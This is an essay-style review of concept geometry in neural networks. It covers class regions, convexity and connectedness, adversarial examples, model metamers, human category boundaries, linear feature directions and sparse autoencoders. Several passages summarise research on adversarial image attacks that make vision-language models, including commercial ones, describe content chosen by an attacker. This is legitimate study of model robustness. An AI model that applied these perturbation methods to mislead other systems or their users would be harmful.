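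The collapse also has limits within image classification. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes it as gradual, with signs appearing before the training error reaches zero and convergence continuing afterwards. Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms their finding but reports that test images did not collapse in the same way in a ResNet18 network trained on small photographs. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists the number of parameters, the training loss and the optimisation process among the conditions that affect the collapse.

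There is no reason to expect the same result for "cat" in a language model. A classifier can reach zero training error because every photograph has one correct label, but a sentence that begins "The cat" can continue in many ways. A language model's training labels are the next words, so grouping vectors by label would tend to divide "cat" by what follows it.

### The size of a class

Most layers do not collapse classes to points, so the size and shape of each class's cloud still matter. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) develops a theory of how many such clouds a hyperplane can separate. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) defines a representation's capacity as the critical number of separable classes per unit, and explains that it depends on the clouds' radius and dimension.

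Two extreme cases show how much these properties matter. If each class is a single point, Cover's count gives a capacity of 2. Now suppose that each class extends very far in D directions. A hyperplane can keep such a class on one side only if it runs parallel to all of them. With P classes in N dimensions, this uses up PD dimensions and leaves N − PD, in which each class again acts as a point. The limit is therefore P = 2(N − PD), or

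P/N = 1/(D + ½).

In a layer with 4,096 units, a hyperplane could separate about 8,192 points, but only about 390 classes if each extends far in ten directions.

Real classes fall between these extremes, so *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) uses an effective radius and an effective dimension to summarise how a cloud's shape affects its separability. For some clouds of sampled points, the effective dimension should grow with the logarithm of the number of samples. A researcher who records a network's responses to 1,000 photographs of cats instead of ten could find a dimension three times as high in the same network.

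But we cannot tell from capacity whether a class is in one piece. If two groups of cats are on the same side of a hyperplane, every point between them is too. Filling the gap with more cats therefore wouldn't change whether the hyperplane separates cats from dogs. To find out, researchers have to examine the space between the members of a class.

### Are the regions connected?

A region is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path that stays inside it. Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for such paths between images that a network gave the same label, and concluded that the regions of state-of-the-art classifiers appear to be connected. The paths were often nearly straight, according to Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*.

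A connected region can still have a hole, as a ring does. Swaminathan and Akgün therefore joined four images with the same label into a loop and tried to fill it with a surface that also kept the label. They started with a simple patch between the four images and checked points on it. Wherever the label changed, they divided the patch into four smaller ones and moved the wrongly labelled corners until the network gave the right label. They stopped when the patches passed a check on a grid of points or were so small that their corners differed by no more than about half a grey level per pixel.

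They tried 1,000 loops in each of six ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers, and filled all 6,000. For 61, they first had to substitute other images or repeat a run with missing output. The simple starting patch was enough for only 6.5 to 41.5 percent of loops, depending on the network, so many of the surfaces had to bend around other regions. In a control region with a known hole, the method failed to fill loops around the hole, as it should, when the hole was large enough to detect.

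Training made the loops easier to fill. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 2,000 loops in two trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. About 82 percent of the points on the starting patch had the right label in the trained networks, compared with 7 percent in the random ones. The comparison is imperfect because an untrained network puts almost every image in the same class, so they had to adjust its output scores to get several classes.

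These experiments concern regions of images, not of activation vectors, but part of the result applies to both. Activation vectors change continuously as the pixels change, so a path of images with the label "cat" produces a path of vectors in the "cat" region of every later layer. If the images form one connected set, so do the vectors they produce. The full region may still have separate pieces containing no vectors that an image can produce.

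It is less clear that a connected region is a single concept. The method does not keep the images along a path realistic, and their pixel values may fall outside the normal range. Since small, carefully chosen changes can alter a network's label, a path from a tabby to a Siamese may pass through images that no person would recognise as cats. Photographs of the two breeds could then form widely separated clusters, like those at −3 and 3, with only unnatural images between them.

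### How convex are they?

Convexity is a stricter requirement, because the straight line between any two members must stay in the region. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured it in networks for photographs, speech, movement, text and medical images. To get a Euclidean score, they chose pairs of vectors from the same predicted class and passed ten evenly spaced points on the line between them through the rest of the network. The score is the share of points that received the same label as the two ends.

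A second score uses paths through the data instead of straight lines. Each recorded vector links to its ten nearest neighbours, and the path between two members of a class is the shortest route through these links. The score is the share of intermediate vectors on that route that belong to the class, or zero if no route exists.

The two scores can disagree about a concept with two clusters. Suppose the cats cluster at −3 and 3, and the network labels everything in between "cat", although no photograph produces those values. The Euclidean score is perfect. But if no links join the clusters, the score based on neighbours is zero for every pair with one cat from each. In practice, Tětková and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between the two scores.

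Both scores were well above the level for random labels in all five domains, and they generally rose after the researchers trained the whole network on the relevant classes. This is good evidence that the regions are far from random collections of small, scattered pieces, but a concept with a high score could still occupy several separate regions. Suppose cats form two equally large clusters, and dogs occupy the middle third of each line between them. Two-thirds of the points on such a line still count as cats. About half of all pairs of cats lie within one cluster and score 100 percent, so the class as a whole scores about 83 percent.

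The Euclidean score is perfect in the last layer because the output layer assigns the label k with the largest w_k·h + b_k. This makes each label's region an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex. The measurements are therefore informative only for earlier layers, where the rest of the network could have made a region non-convex.

Tětková and colleagues also asked whether convexity helps a network learn. The network tended to end up better at recognising classes whose regions were more convex before training on the final task. The correlations were 0.24 for the Euclidean score and 0.22 for the other, so each score accounts for only about 5 or 6 percent of the variation. Some classes may simply be easier, which would explain both their convexity and the network's better recognition of them.

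For text, the researchers used RoBERTa and about 18,000 posts from 20 internet newsgroups, with each newsgroup as a class. This extends the result to a language model, but the topic of a whole post is very different from the concept "cat" at one word. The labels also came from an output layer that the researchers had trained on those topics. A comparable test in LLaMA-3 could put points between the vectors of two occurrences of "cat" into the model and check whether it still continues the text as if the word were "cat". If it failed to do so at points in the middle, that would be much stronger evidence for separate regions than a drop in detection.

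### Do separately trained networks agree?

Two networks' regions can have the same shape without the networks representing the same concepts as similar. Neural collapse is the extreme case. If two fully collapsed classifiers have the same number of classes, their class means form the same figure, apart from size and orientation. But all the classes are equally far apart, so the distances don't show whether a cat is more like a dog or a lorry.

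Wu and colleagues compared small recurrent networks of 12, 24 and 48 units and found that the activity of all three reflected the patterns in the text. Their unsupervised method also found similar numbers of chunks in models with different architectures. This is modest agreement, since two networks can have the same number of regions but arrange them quite differently.

*A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CATS Net, a model in which each concept is a vector of 20 numbers. An existing image network, ResNet50, turns a photograph into 2,048 features. One part of CATS Net converts the concept vector into numbers between 0 and 1, which multiply the features, and another part uses the result to output yes or no. With the vector for "apple", the network classifies the photograph as showing an apple or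 not. Training alternates between adjusting the network's weights and adjusting the concept vectors.

A region in this space is a set of concept vectors that make the network test for the same concept, not a set of activation vectors produced by photographs. Guo and colleagues encouraged such regions during training by adding random noise of up to 0.1 to each of a concept vector's 20 numbers, so the network had to answer correctly throughout a small cube around each vector. One concept can also have many suitable vectors. In one experiment, they fixed a network's weights and found 97 different vectors for each category. Testing the points between these vectors would show whether the vectors belong to one region or several.

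They then trained 30 networks from different random starting points on ImageNet. Accuracy for individual categories ranged from 86 to 100 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Guo and colleagues compared the distances between concepts rather than the networks' vectors, which are not directly comparable because the 20 axes have no fixed meaning. They found that 14 networks shared a dominant organisation. These 14 also matched data on human concepts and brain activity more closely. Guo and colleagues suggest that different systems arrive at similar solutions under similar constraints.

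Their other results suggest that the agreement is weak. They compared the networks' distances between 332 concepts with a model based on people's similarity judgements. The correlation was 0.29 for the average of all 30 networks but only about 0.065 for a typical single network. Suppose that each network's distances consist of a part common to all networks and a part specific to that network, and that the specific parts are independent. Averaging leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the rest by 30. For averaging to raise the correlation this much, the common part would have to account for only about 2 percent of the variance in a single network. This rough estimate implies that the distances between concepts in two randomly chosen networks would be only very weakly correlated.

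An experiment on communication between networks suggests that they have more structure in common. Guo and colleagues trained a "teacher" network on all 100 categories of CIFAR-100 and a "student" on 99, then trained a third network to translate the teacher's concept vectors into the student's. Given the translated vector for the missing category, the student recognised that category with an average accuracy of 73 percent over 100 such teacher-student pairs. The translation must preserve something that applies to new concepts, but the student may not have acquired the exact concept. If half the test images show apples, a vector for "round fruit" that matches half the apples and excludes 96 percent of the other images also achieves 73 percent.

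One reason for the weak agreement may be that the arrangement of the vectors hardly affects these networks' accuracy. When Guo and colleagues gave each category a fixed random vector instead of a learned one, accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points, because the rest of the network could compensate. When each module had one layer instead of three, accuracy with random vectors fell from 94 to 79 percent, and learned vectors restored it to 95 percent. Networks with less capacity may therefore arrange their concepts more similarly, because they are less able to compensate for a poor arrangement.

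## Does the network treat as alike the same inputs that people do?

Whether two inputs count as the same entity depends on who or what perceives them. So far the perceiver has been the network, or a researcher with a detector. For a network's "cat" region to match the human concept, the network must also sort photographs as people do. We assume for now that people give every photograph one definite label.

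A network can disagree with people about a pair of photographs in two ways. It may give different labels to two pictures that both show cats, or the same label to a cat and a dog. If it labels one cat "dog", it does both, because it separates that cat from the other cats and groups it with the dogs. As Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, there are two ways to produce such a picture. We can alter a picture of a cat until the network's label changes to "dog", although people still see a cat, or alter a picture of a dog until people see a cat, although the network still labels it "dog".

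A network can separate inputs that people treat as alike, or merge inputs that people tell apart. The difference between these two mismatches matters more for activation vectors than for labels. If two cats have different vectors in one layer, later layers can still give them the same label. But if a cat and a dog have exactly the same vector in that layer, no later layer can separate them.

### Splitting what people join

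An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. For example, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a cat may change the network's label to "dog", although people still see a cat.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, show how many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a classifier computes the score s(x) = w·x + b from an image x of d numbers, and outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. We may change each number by at most ε. To lower the score as far as possible, we subtract ε wherever the weight is positive and add ε wherever it is negative. Coordinate i then lowers the score by ε|w_i|, so the total fall is

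s(x) − s(x′) = ε Σ |w_i|, summed over all i from 1 to d.

If the average absolute weight is m and there are d coordinates, the fall is εmd. It grows with d, while the change to each coordinate stays at ε.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 numbers. Suppose they run from 0 to 1 and ε is 1/255, a single step in an ordinary image file. With an average absolute weight of 0.01, the score can fall by 150,528 × 0.01/255 ≈ 5.9, so a cat photograph's score can drop from 3 to −2.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, they typically change the score by only about 0.015. A classifier can therefore be very reliable under ordinary camera noise and still fail when someone chooses the sign of each change.

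Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. They shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range, using the classifier's weights to choose the direction. The error rate rose to 99 percent, although people can still read such digits easily. For deep networks, they chose the direction using the gradient of the training cost with respect to the pixels. In one example, changing each pixel value by about one step changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph. A smaller network for digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Including altered images in its training reduced its error rate on such images to 17.9 percent.

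The linear calculation is probably not the full explanation for deep networks. Many are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into pieces and compute a linear function on each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each image. But the number of pieces does not show how much the slope changes between them, so small effects could still add up along the path.

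A change too small for people to see can move an image out of the cat region even when that region is convex. Suppose a layer has one unit, whose activity is the score s(x) from the example. The cat region is then every activity above 0, which is a convex set. A cat image can score 3, well inside the region, and such a change can still move it across the boundary, because the step from pixels to activity turns the small change into a large distance. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) also reports very different vectors for images that people could not tell apart, in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

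Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have the same problem because they rely on vectors from similar image networks. According to *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), the usual way to mislead them is to alter an image faintly until its vectors in several public networks approach those of a target image. The altered image can also mislead models whose parameters are secret. The same technique can be used defensively, for example to make image puzzles harder for bots or to protect the privacy of faces.

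Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In their best results, up to 97 percent of altered images led a model to describe content chosen by the attacker instead of what the image showed, and up to 93 percent did so when they had not queried the model beforehand. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) studies such substitutions in the open model Qwen3-VL with changes of at most 4/255 per pixel value. Despite much larger models and training sets, networks therefore still treat some inputs differently that people treat as alike.

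People may notice some of these changes. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a study in which participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images and tried to pick out the altered ones. They identified 42 percent of the altered images when changes were limited to 16/255, and 27.4 percent when the limit was 8/255. To tell how visible the changes were, we would also need to know how often participants mistook clean images for altered ones. For the concept "cat", though, it is enough that people still see a cat, even if they can tell that someone has altered the picture.

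### Joining what people split

Every useful classifier ignores many differences between its inputs. If a layer of 4,096 units were a linear function of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph, those numbers could change in at least 146,432 independent directions without changing the layer's activation vector. Much of this invariance is desirable, since a classifier should still recognize a cat in dimmer light. Jacobsen and colleagues call the invariance excessive when the ignored changes matter to people.

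Suppose every cat in the training photographs has pointed ears and every dog has floppy ones. A network can sort them perfectly by the ears alone. If an artist turns a picture of a cat into a German shepherd by repainting everything except the ears, the activation vector stays the same and the network still outputs "cat".

To find real cases, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, which turns an image of d numbers into d other numbers from which one can recover the image exactly. The first 1,000 are the scores for the ImageNet categories, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the image that supplied the ignored numbers, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the other image, so a picture that looked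 like a dog could get the scores of a cat.

The classifier was about as accurate on ordinary photographs as ResNet18, a standard network. Its error rate was 29.5 percent, compared with 30.4 percent for ResNet18. Jacobsen and colleagues also found the failure in ResNet152, a deeper standard network that is not invertible, by adjusting the pixels of one image until the network's scores for it nearly matched those for another image.

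A network can treat inputs from different classes as alike even when the task defines each class exactly. One network had to decide whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10, and it did so with 100 percent accuracy. Yet researchers could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. The network had learned to distinguish the two kinds of point in the training data by something other than the radius.

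Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using the rest of it. They therefore trained a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trained the network to make that classifier fail. This moves the relevant information into the scores.

Training against adversarial examples can make the problem worse, as Jacobsen (2019) argues in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Suppose that people call every input below 0 a cat and every input above 0 a dog. If we train a network to give the same label to everything within 0.3 of a cat at −0.1, it has to label 0.2 a cat, which people call a dog. Jacobsen found that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter an input's class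 but leave the classifier's label the same.

The relevant difference between two images can also be lost before they reach the first layer. Many models first shrink the image, and if this step averages neighbouring pixels, the pairs (100, 100) and (120, 80) both become 100. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) used patterns that cancel out similarly to construct pairs of images that have different correct answers but reach a vision-language model as identical data. This worked for 17 of the 20 resizing configurations they examined, and they proved that their construction was impossible for the other three. On such a pair, a model that judges whether a statement about the image is correct averages exactly 50% accuracy, however long it reasons. Cakiroglu and colleagues say that these constructed pairs do not explain a model's errors on natural images.

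Vectors that are close but not identical are less conclusive. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) gives an example of two similar-looking images whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.96, as part of its evidence that images and captions have different similarity structures. But the two vectors still differ, so some classifier can tell the images apart.

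*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures two ways a model can disagree with people about how well a caption fits an image. The model's score should hardly change when the caption is paraphrased, and it should fall when the caption names the wrong object, colour or number. Both measurements are needed because a model that gave every caption the same score would do perfectly on the paraphrases and fail completely on the wrong captions.

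### Model metamers

In vision research, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical to a person, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) constructed metamers for networks, which are images that produce nearly the same activation vector as a natural photograph, and asked people what these images showed.

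To make a model metamer, they record the activation vector A that a photograph produces at some stage of the network. They then start from an image of random noise, whose vector is A′, and repeatedly adjust its pixels to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.

The network's weights stay fixed, and the procedure runs for 24,000 steps. The difference between the two vectors never reaches exactly zero, so Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its vector matched the photograph's better than expected by chance on three measures. They estimated chance from a million random pairs of training images.

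The researchers used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as cats and dogs. On each trial, an online participant saw a photograph or metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then chose the image's category from 16 icons. Random guessing would be right 6.25 percent of the time. In an earlier laboratory experiment, people recognised about 89 percent of natural photographs. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers analysed data from 270 participants in 12 experiments.

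For all ten standard networks in the main experiments, people recognised fewer metamers from later stages than from earlier ones. Metamers from early stages closely resembled the original photographs. At the latest stages, people's recognition was near chance and many of the images looked like noise, although the networks recognised them as accurately as they did the photographs. Networks trained without category labels gave similar results. So did two speech networks, where listeners choosing from 793 words could rarely identify the right one from a late-stage metamer.

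This means that the late-stage region for a concept such as "cat" contains images that no person would call a cat, some of them almost exactly where a real cat is. It does not mean that the network confuses cats with dogs. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like noise, so a search that starts from noise and has many free directions is likely to find noisy images. The invertible network of Jacobsen and colleagues gives more direct evidence of confusion, because its images have recognisable content of the wrong kind.

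Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though not as easy as natural images. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted adversarial examples better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. The two properties are logically separate. A network's cat region has to include everything that people call a cat to avoid separating inputs that people group together, and it has to exclude everything else to avoid grouping inputs that people separate.

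Other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers too, so much of what a network ignores is peculiar to it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that people recognise metamers more easily when they match several networks at once. The overlap of several networks' "cat" regions may therefore be closer to the human category than any single region is. However, the overlap still contains errors that the networks share, and the attacks on commercial models depend on such errors.

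People might also have individual peculiarities of this kind. Feather and colleagues could not test this, because their method requires access to a system's internal activity. *MAME* describes a method that instead uses people's responses to search for human metamers.

### Where people draw the boundary

Human categories don't always provide the single correct label that these comparisons assume. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch found that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. They consider an orange a more typical fruit than a squash, for instance. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), which compares language models with people, uses her 1975 ratings of 552 items in ten categories.

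A category can have a sharp boundary even if some of its members are more typical than others. A penguin is an atypical bird, but it is certainly a bird. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) discusses the similar case of grandmothers. A typical grandmother has white hair and bakes cookies, but any mother of a parent is a grandmother.

*Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978) provides better evidence for a vague boundary, because its participants were asked about membership directly. Thirty students judged in two sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. For furniture, they agreed with one another and with their earlier answers about clear members such as chairs and clear non-members such as cucumbers. They disagreed with one another about intermediate items such as bookends, and often changed their answers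 between sessions.

If people disagreed only because each had a different sharp boundary, each person would give the same answers in both sessions. They often did not, so even one person's category of furniture seems to have no fixed boundary. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* describes an earlier study by Hampton that also found no obvious break between members and non-members. People just barely counted sinks as kitchen utensils and just barely excluded sponges.

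Let p(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen person calls picture x a cat on a given occasion. A sharp region either contains x or doesn't, so if p(x) is 0.6, it matches at most 60 percent of people's answers about x. If people agree completely about 80 of 100 pictures and p is 0.6 for the other 20, the best possible sharp region matches 92 percent of all the answers.

A perfect score is the wrong standard for borderline cases. With p = 0.6, two people chosen at random give the same answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A network that always gave the majority's answer would agree with a random person with probability 0.6.

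A sharp boundary also has to separate some images that people cannot tell apart. If a series of images turns a cat into a dog in steps too small to see, the label must change between two neighbouring images. Such a change is unavoidable if it occurs where people are unsure which animal they see. An adversarial example is different because the label changes at an image that people clearly recognise as a cat.

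Hampton's model explains graded answers while still treating a concept as a region. It combines a prototype with a cut-off on similarity. If the cut-off varies between people and occasions, the answers vary too. For the balls described earlier, the cut-off is the radius. If the radius is equally likely to take any value between 1 and 2, a vector 1.4 from the centre is inside the ball on 60 percent of occasions.

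When Hampton reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, he found a strong relation between an item's typicality and the probability that people would say it belonged to the category, but also systematic exceptions. Appearance tended to matter more for judgements of typicality, and underlying nature for judgements of membership. In earlier work, he had asked people about the offspring of two zebras that looked and behaved just like a horse because of a special diet. Only a third said it was really a zebra. If people disagree about whether descent or appearance determines membership, there is no single human answer for a network that receives only pixels to match.

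### Degrees of membership and ordinary inputs

We could replace the region with a function q(h) that gives each activation vector h a degree of membership between 0 and 1, and require q(f(x)) = p(x) for every image x, where f(x) is the image's activation vector. This is stricter in one respect, because q needs different vectors for images that 60 and 70 percent of people call cats, while a sharp region for "cat" needs different vectors only for cats and non-cats. Researchers can directly measure the degrees of membership that people assign. In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), for example, participants saw an object with an invented name beside an altered version of it, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the name still applied.

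If membership in a concept is graded, we can no longer simply say that two inputs count as the same thing. We can recover a region by choosing a cut-off, such as q(h) ≥ 0.5, but this brings back the sharp boundary. A value such as 0.5 is also ambiguous. A network might give it to a blurred photograph of an ordinary dog, because the evidence is poor, or to a clear photograph of a wolf-dog hybrid, because the category itself is unclear.

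Degrees of membership also don't help with clear cases that the network gets wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassified altered digits with 97.6 percent confidence, so it did not treat them as borderline. A model metamer of a cat photograph has nearly the same vector as the photograph, so any function q that changes smoothly gives both nearly the same degree.

*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) notes that earlier studies found only a moderate correlation between language models' and people's judgements of typicality. Its own test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two statements that place different items in the same category. The models identified the more typical item more accurately when people judged the two items to differ more in typicality. This is evidence about the models' outputs, and the regions in their representation spaces could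 be organised differently.

Another reply is to require agreement only on inputs like those the network receives in use. This excludes most metamers, since a camera is very unlikely to produce them. It also fits what Feather and colleagues observed: networks often respond to natural images and sounds much as people do, but behave very differently on signals outside that range. Many different functions fit the same training data, so the data do not determine how a network behaves on other inputs.

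With this restriction, we can estimate agreement by sampling. If a network agrees with people on all of 3,000 independently drawn images, we can be about 95 percent confident that it disagrees on fewer than one in a thousand images from the same source. But we can't conclude anything about the rest of the region from this sample.

The claim also depends on which inputs count as ordinary. These could include distorted photographs like those in the *LAION-C* (2025) benchmark, for which 19 people sorted such images into 16 classes. However, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's accuracy on unusual images and how recognisable its metamers were to people. Ordinary photographs also include borderline cases, such as wolf-dogs and bookends on shelves. And when someone can choose the inputs deliberately, as in the attacks on vision-language models, a sample of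 ordinary photographs no longer represents the inputs the network receives in use.

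## What do regions capture that directions do not, and what do they miss?

Unlike a sharp region, a direction can represent degrees of a concept, and many researchers who study language models prefer to describe concepts this way. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has a feature direction, which we can write as a vector v of length 1, and the concept's strength is how far the activation vector extends along v. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, separate two claims within the hypothesis. One is that every concept lies along a one-dimensional line. The other is that an activation vector is a sum of a few such contributions:

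h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Here f_i is the strength of concept i, which is zero for most concepts on any one occasion.

The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) lists evidence for such directions. Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of places and dates, and Marks and Tegmark found a "truth direction" that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. These results concern what an observer can read from a vector. A stricter definition also covers how the model uses that vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a version for yes-or-no attributes, in which adding a multiple of an attribute's direction to the vector must raise the attribute's probability.

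### A black cat

Suppose a layer has a "cat" direction (1, 0) and an independent "black" direction (0, 1). A plain cat gives the vector (3, 0), and a black cat gives (3, 2). The dot products of (3, 2) with the two directions are 3 and 2, so we can read off both concepts and their strengths.

A ball centered on the plain cats at (3, 0) needs a squared radius of at least 4 to include the black cat. It then also includes (1, 0), where the cat concept is only a third as strong as in a plain cat. The problem grows with each added attribute. If being wet and being asleep also have independent directions, and each attribute has strength 2, then a wet, sleeping black cat is at a squared distance of 3 × 4 = 12 from the plain cats. The origin, where no concept is active, is at a squared distance of only 9, so any ball centered there on the plain cats that includes this cat also includes the origin.

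Alternatively, the region can ignore the black direction and include every vector whose cat strength is close to 3. This region is a strip between two parallel lines, and it includes the black cat without becoming wider. But we need the cat direction to define the strip, so it is hardly an alternative to the direction account. Population averaging can't always find such a strip, because it drops individual units, and the black direction may involve all of them.

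Directions also represent combinations of concepts compactly. Twenty independent yes-or-no attributes have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Twenty directions can describe them all, whereas using one ball per combination would take about a million balls. Twenty overlapping regions, one per attribute, would also be enough, but each would have to be large enough to include every combination of the other 19 attributes.

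Interventions are also simpler with directions. If we add a third axis for "dog", a black dog is (0, 2, 3). Subtracting 3 along the dog direction and adding 3 along the cat direction gives (3, 2, 0), a black cat. Replacing the vector with the centre of the plain-cat region gives (3, 0, 0), which loses the colour.

Regions have the advantage when categories exclude one another. A sum of directions allows (3, 0, 3), which is a full-strength cat and a full-strength dog at once. A partition puts each point in exactly one cell, so exclusivity is built in, whereas directions require a separate rule for it.

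The two accounts overlap, because a direction with a threshold defines a half-space, which is a region. They differ on which regions matter and on whether a vector's position within a region carries meaning.

### More directions than units

A layer of d units has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis, set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022), is that networks represent many more than d concepts by using nearly perpendicular directions.

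Superposition causes interference between concepts. For example, three concepts can be represented by directions in a plane, each 120 degrees from the others. If only the first concept is active, with strength 1, the activation's dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring negative values gives the right answer. If the first two are both active at strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each appears at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are active at once.

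A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. Among 100,000 random directions, which form about 5 billion pairs, we should expect fewer than one pair with a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that the possible number of features grows exponentially with the number of units, even if a linear function must be able to read each one.

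Wu and colleagues argue for chunks by pointing out that few units respond to only one concept. They argue that methods based on single units or low-dimensional projections are too limited to explain a population's activity. Defenders of linear features can agree about single units, since superposition predicts that each unit will respond to many concepts. But a feature direction assigns a weight to every unit in the layer, so it describes the whole population, as the centre of a ball does. Each concept gets only one number, but thousands of concepts together can use the entire space.

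I think this reply succeeds against the objection to single units, but it succeeds against the objection to projections only for concepts that vary in a single respect, such as strength. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) takes a similar position, that many high-level concepts behave approximately linearly but not all representations do.

### What sparse autoencoders recover

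If activation vectors are sums of a few directions, we can try to learn the directions from the sums. This is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder. It learns a direction d_j for each latent z_j, and the rebuilt vector is

ĥ = b + Σ z_j d_j,

where b is a fixed vector. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_j.

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second keeps most latents at zero. There are usually many times more directions than units, to allow for superposition.

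An autoencoder can have a low value of this loss and still learn the wrong directions. With separate entries for "cat" and "black", it rebuilds the black cat (3, 2) exactly, and its latents add up to 5. With a single entry along (3, 2), it also rebuilds the black cat exactly, but its one active latent is √13 ≈ 3.6. The penalty therefore favours a "black cat" entry if black cats are common enough to justify one, even though the layer in our example has no such direction.

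Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders could recover the known directions used to make artificial vectors. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them to make each vector. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per vector. When some directions were much more common than others, all four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each vector, recovered 43 percent.

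This test is hard because so many directions in so few dimensions interfere strongly. But when all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, so the interference had not destroyed the information. In the same setting, BatchTopK, another kind of sparse autoencoder, recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions, even though it explained about two-thirds of the variance.

Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions that were partly random. The partly random versions scored about as well as the trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge. One of the three partly random versions could still learn a lot, because its directions could move during training until their cosine with their starting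 directions fell to 0.8. At that limit, a unit vector has a component of length 0.6 in a direction learned during training. Even so, good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

### Weekdays on a ring

A region can mark out some concepts that no direction can. Suppose that the seven days of the week lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and that all other words lie at its centre. The centre is the average of the seven days, so any half-space that contains all the days also contains the centre, and no threshold along any direction can separate the days from other words. The region between circles of radius 0.8 and 1.2 separates them perfectly. A ball around the average of the days fails, because the other words lie at its centre. The example supports using regions in general, but not the balls that Wu and colleagues use.

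A single direction can distinguish one day of the week from the others. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a unit circle with Monday at (1, 0), the first coordinates of Sunday and Tuesday are both about 0.62 and those of the other days are lower, so a threshold of 0.8 on that coordinate isolates Monday.

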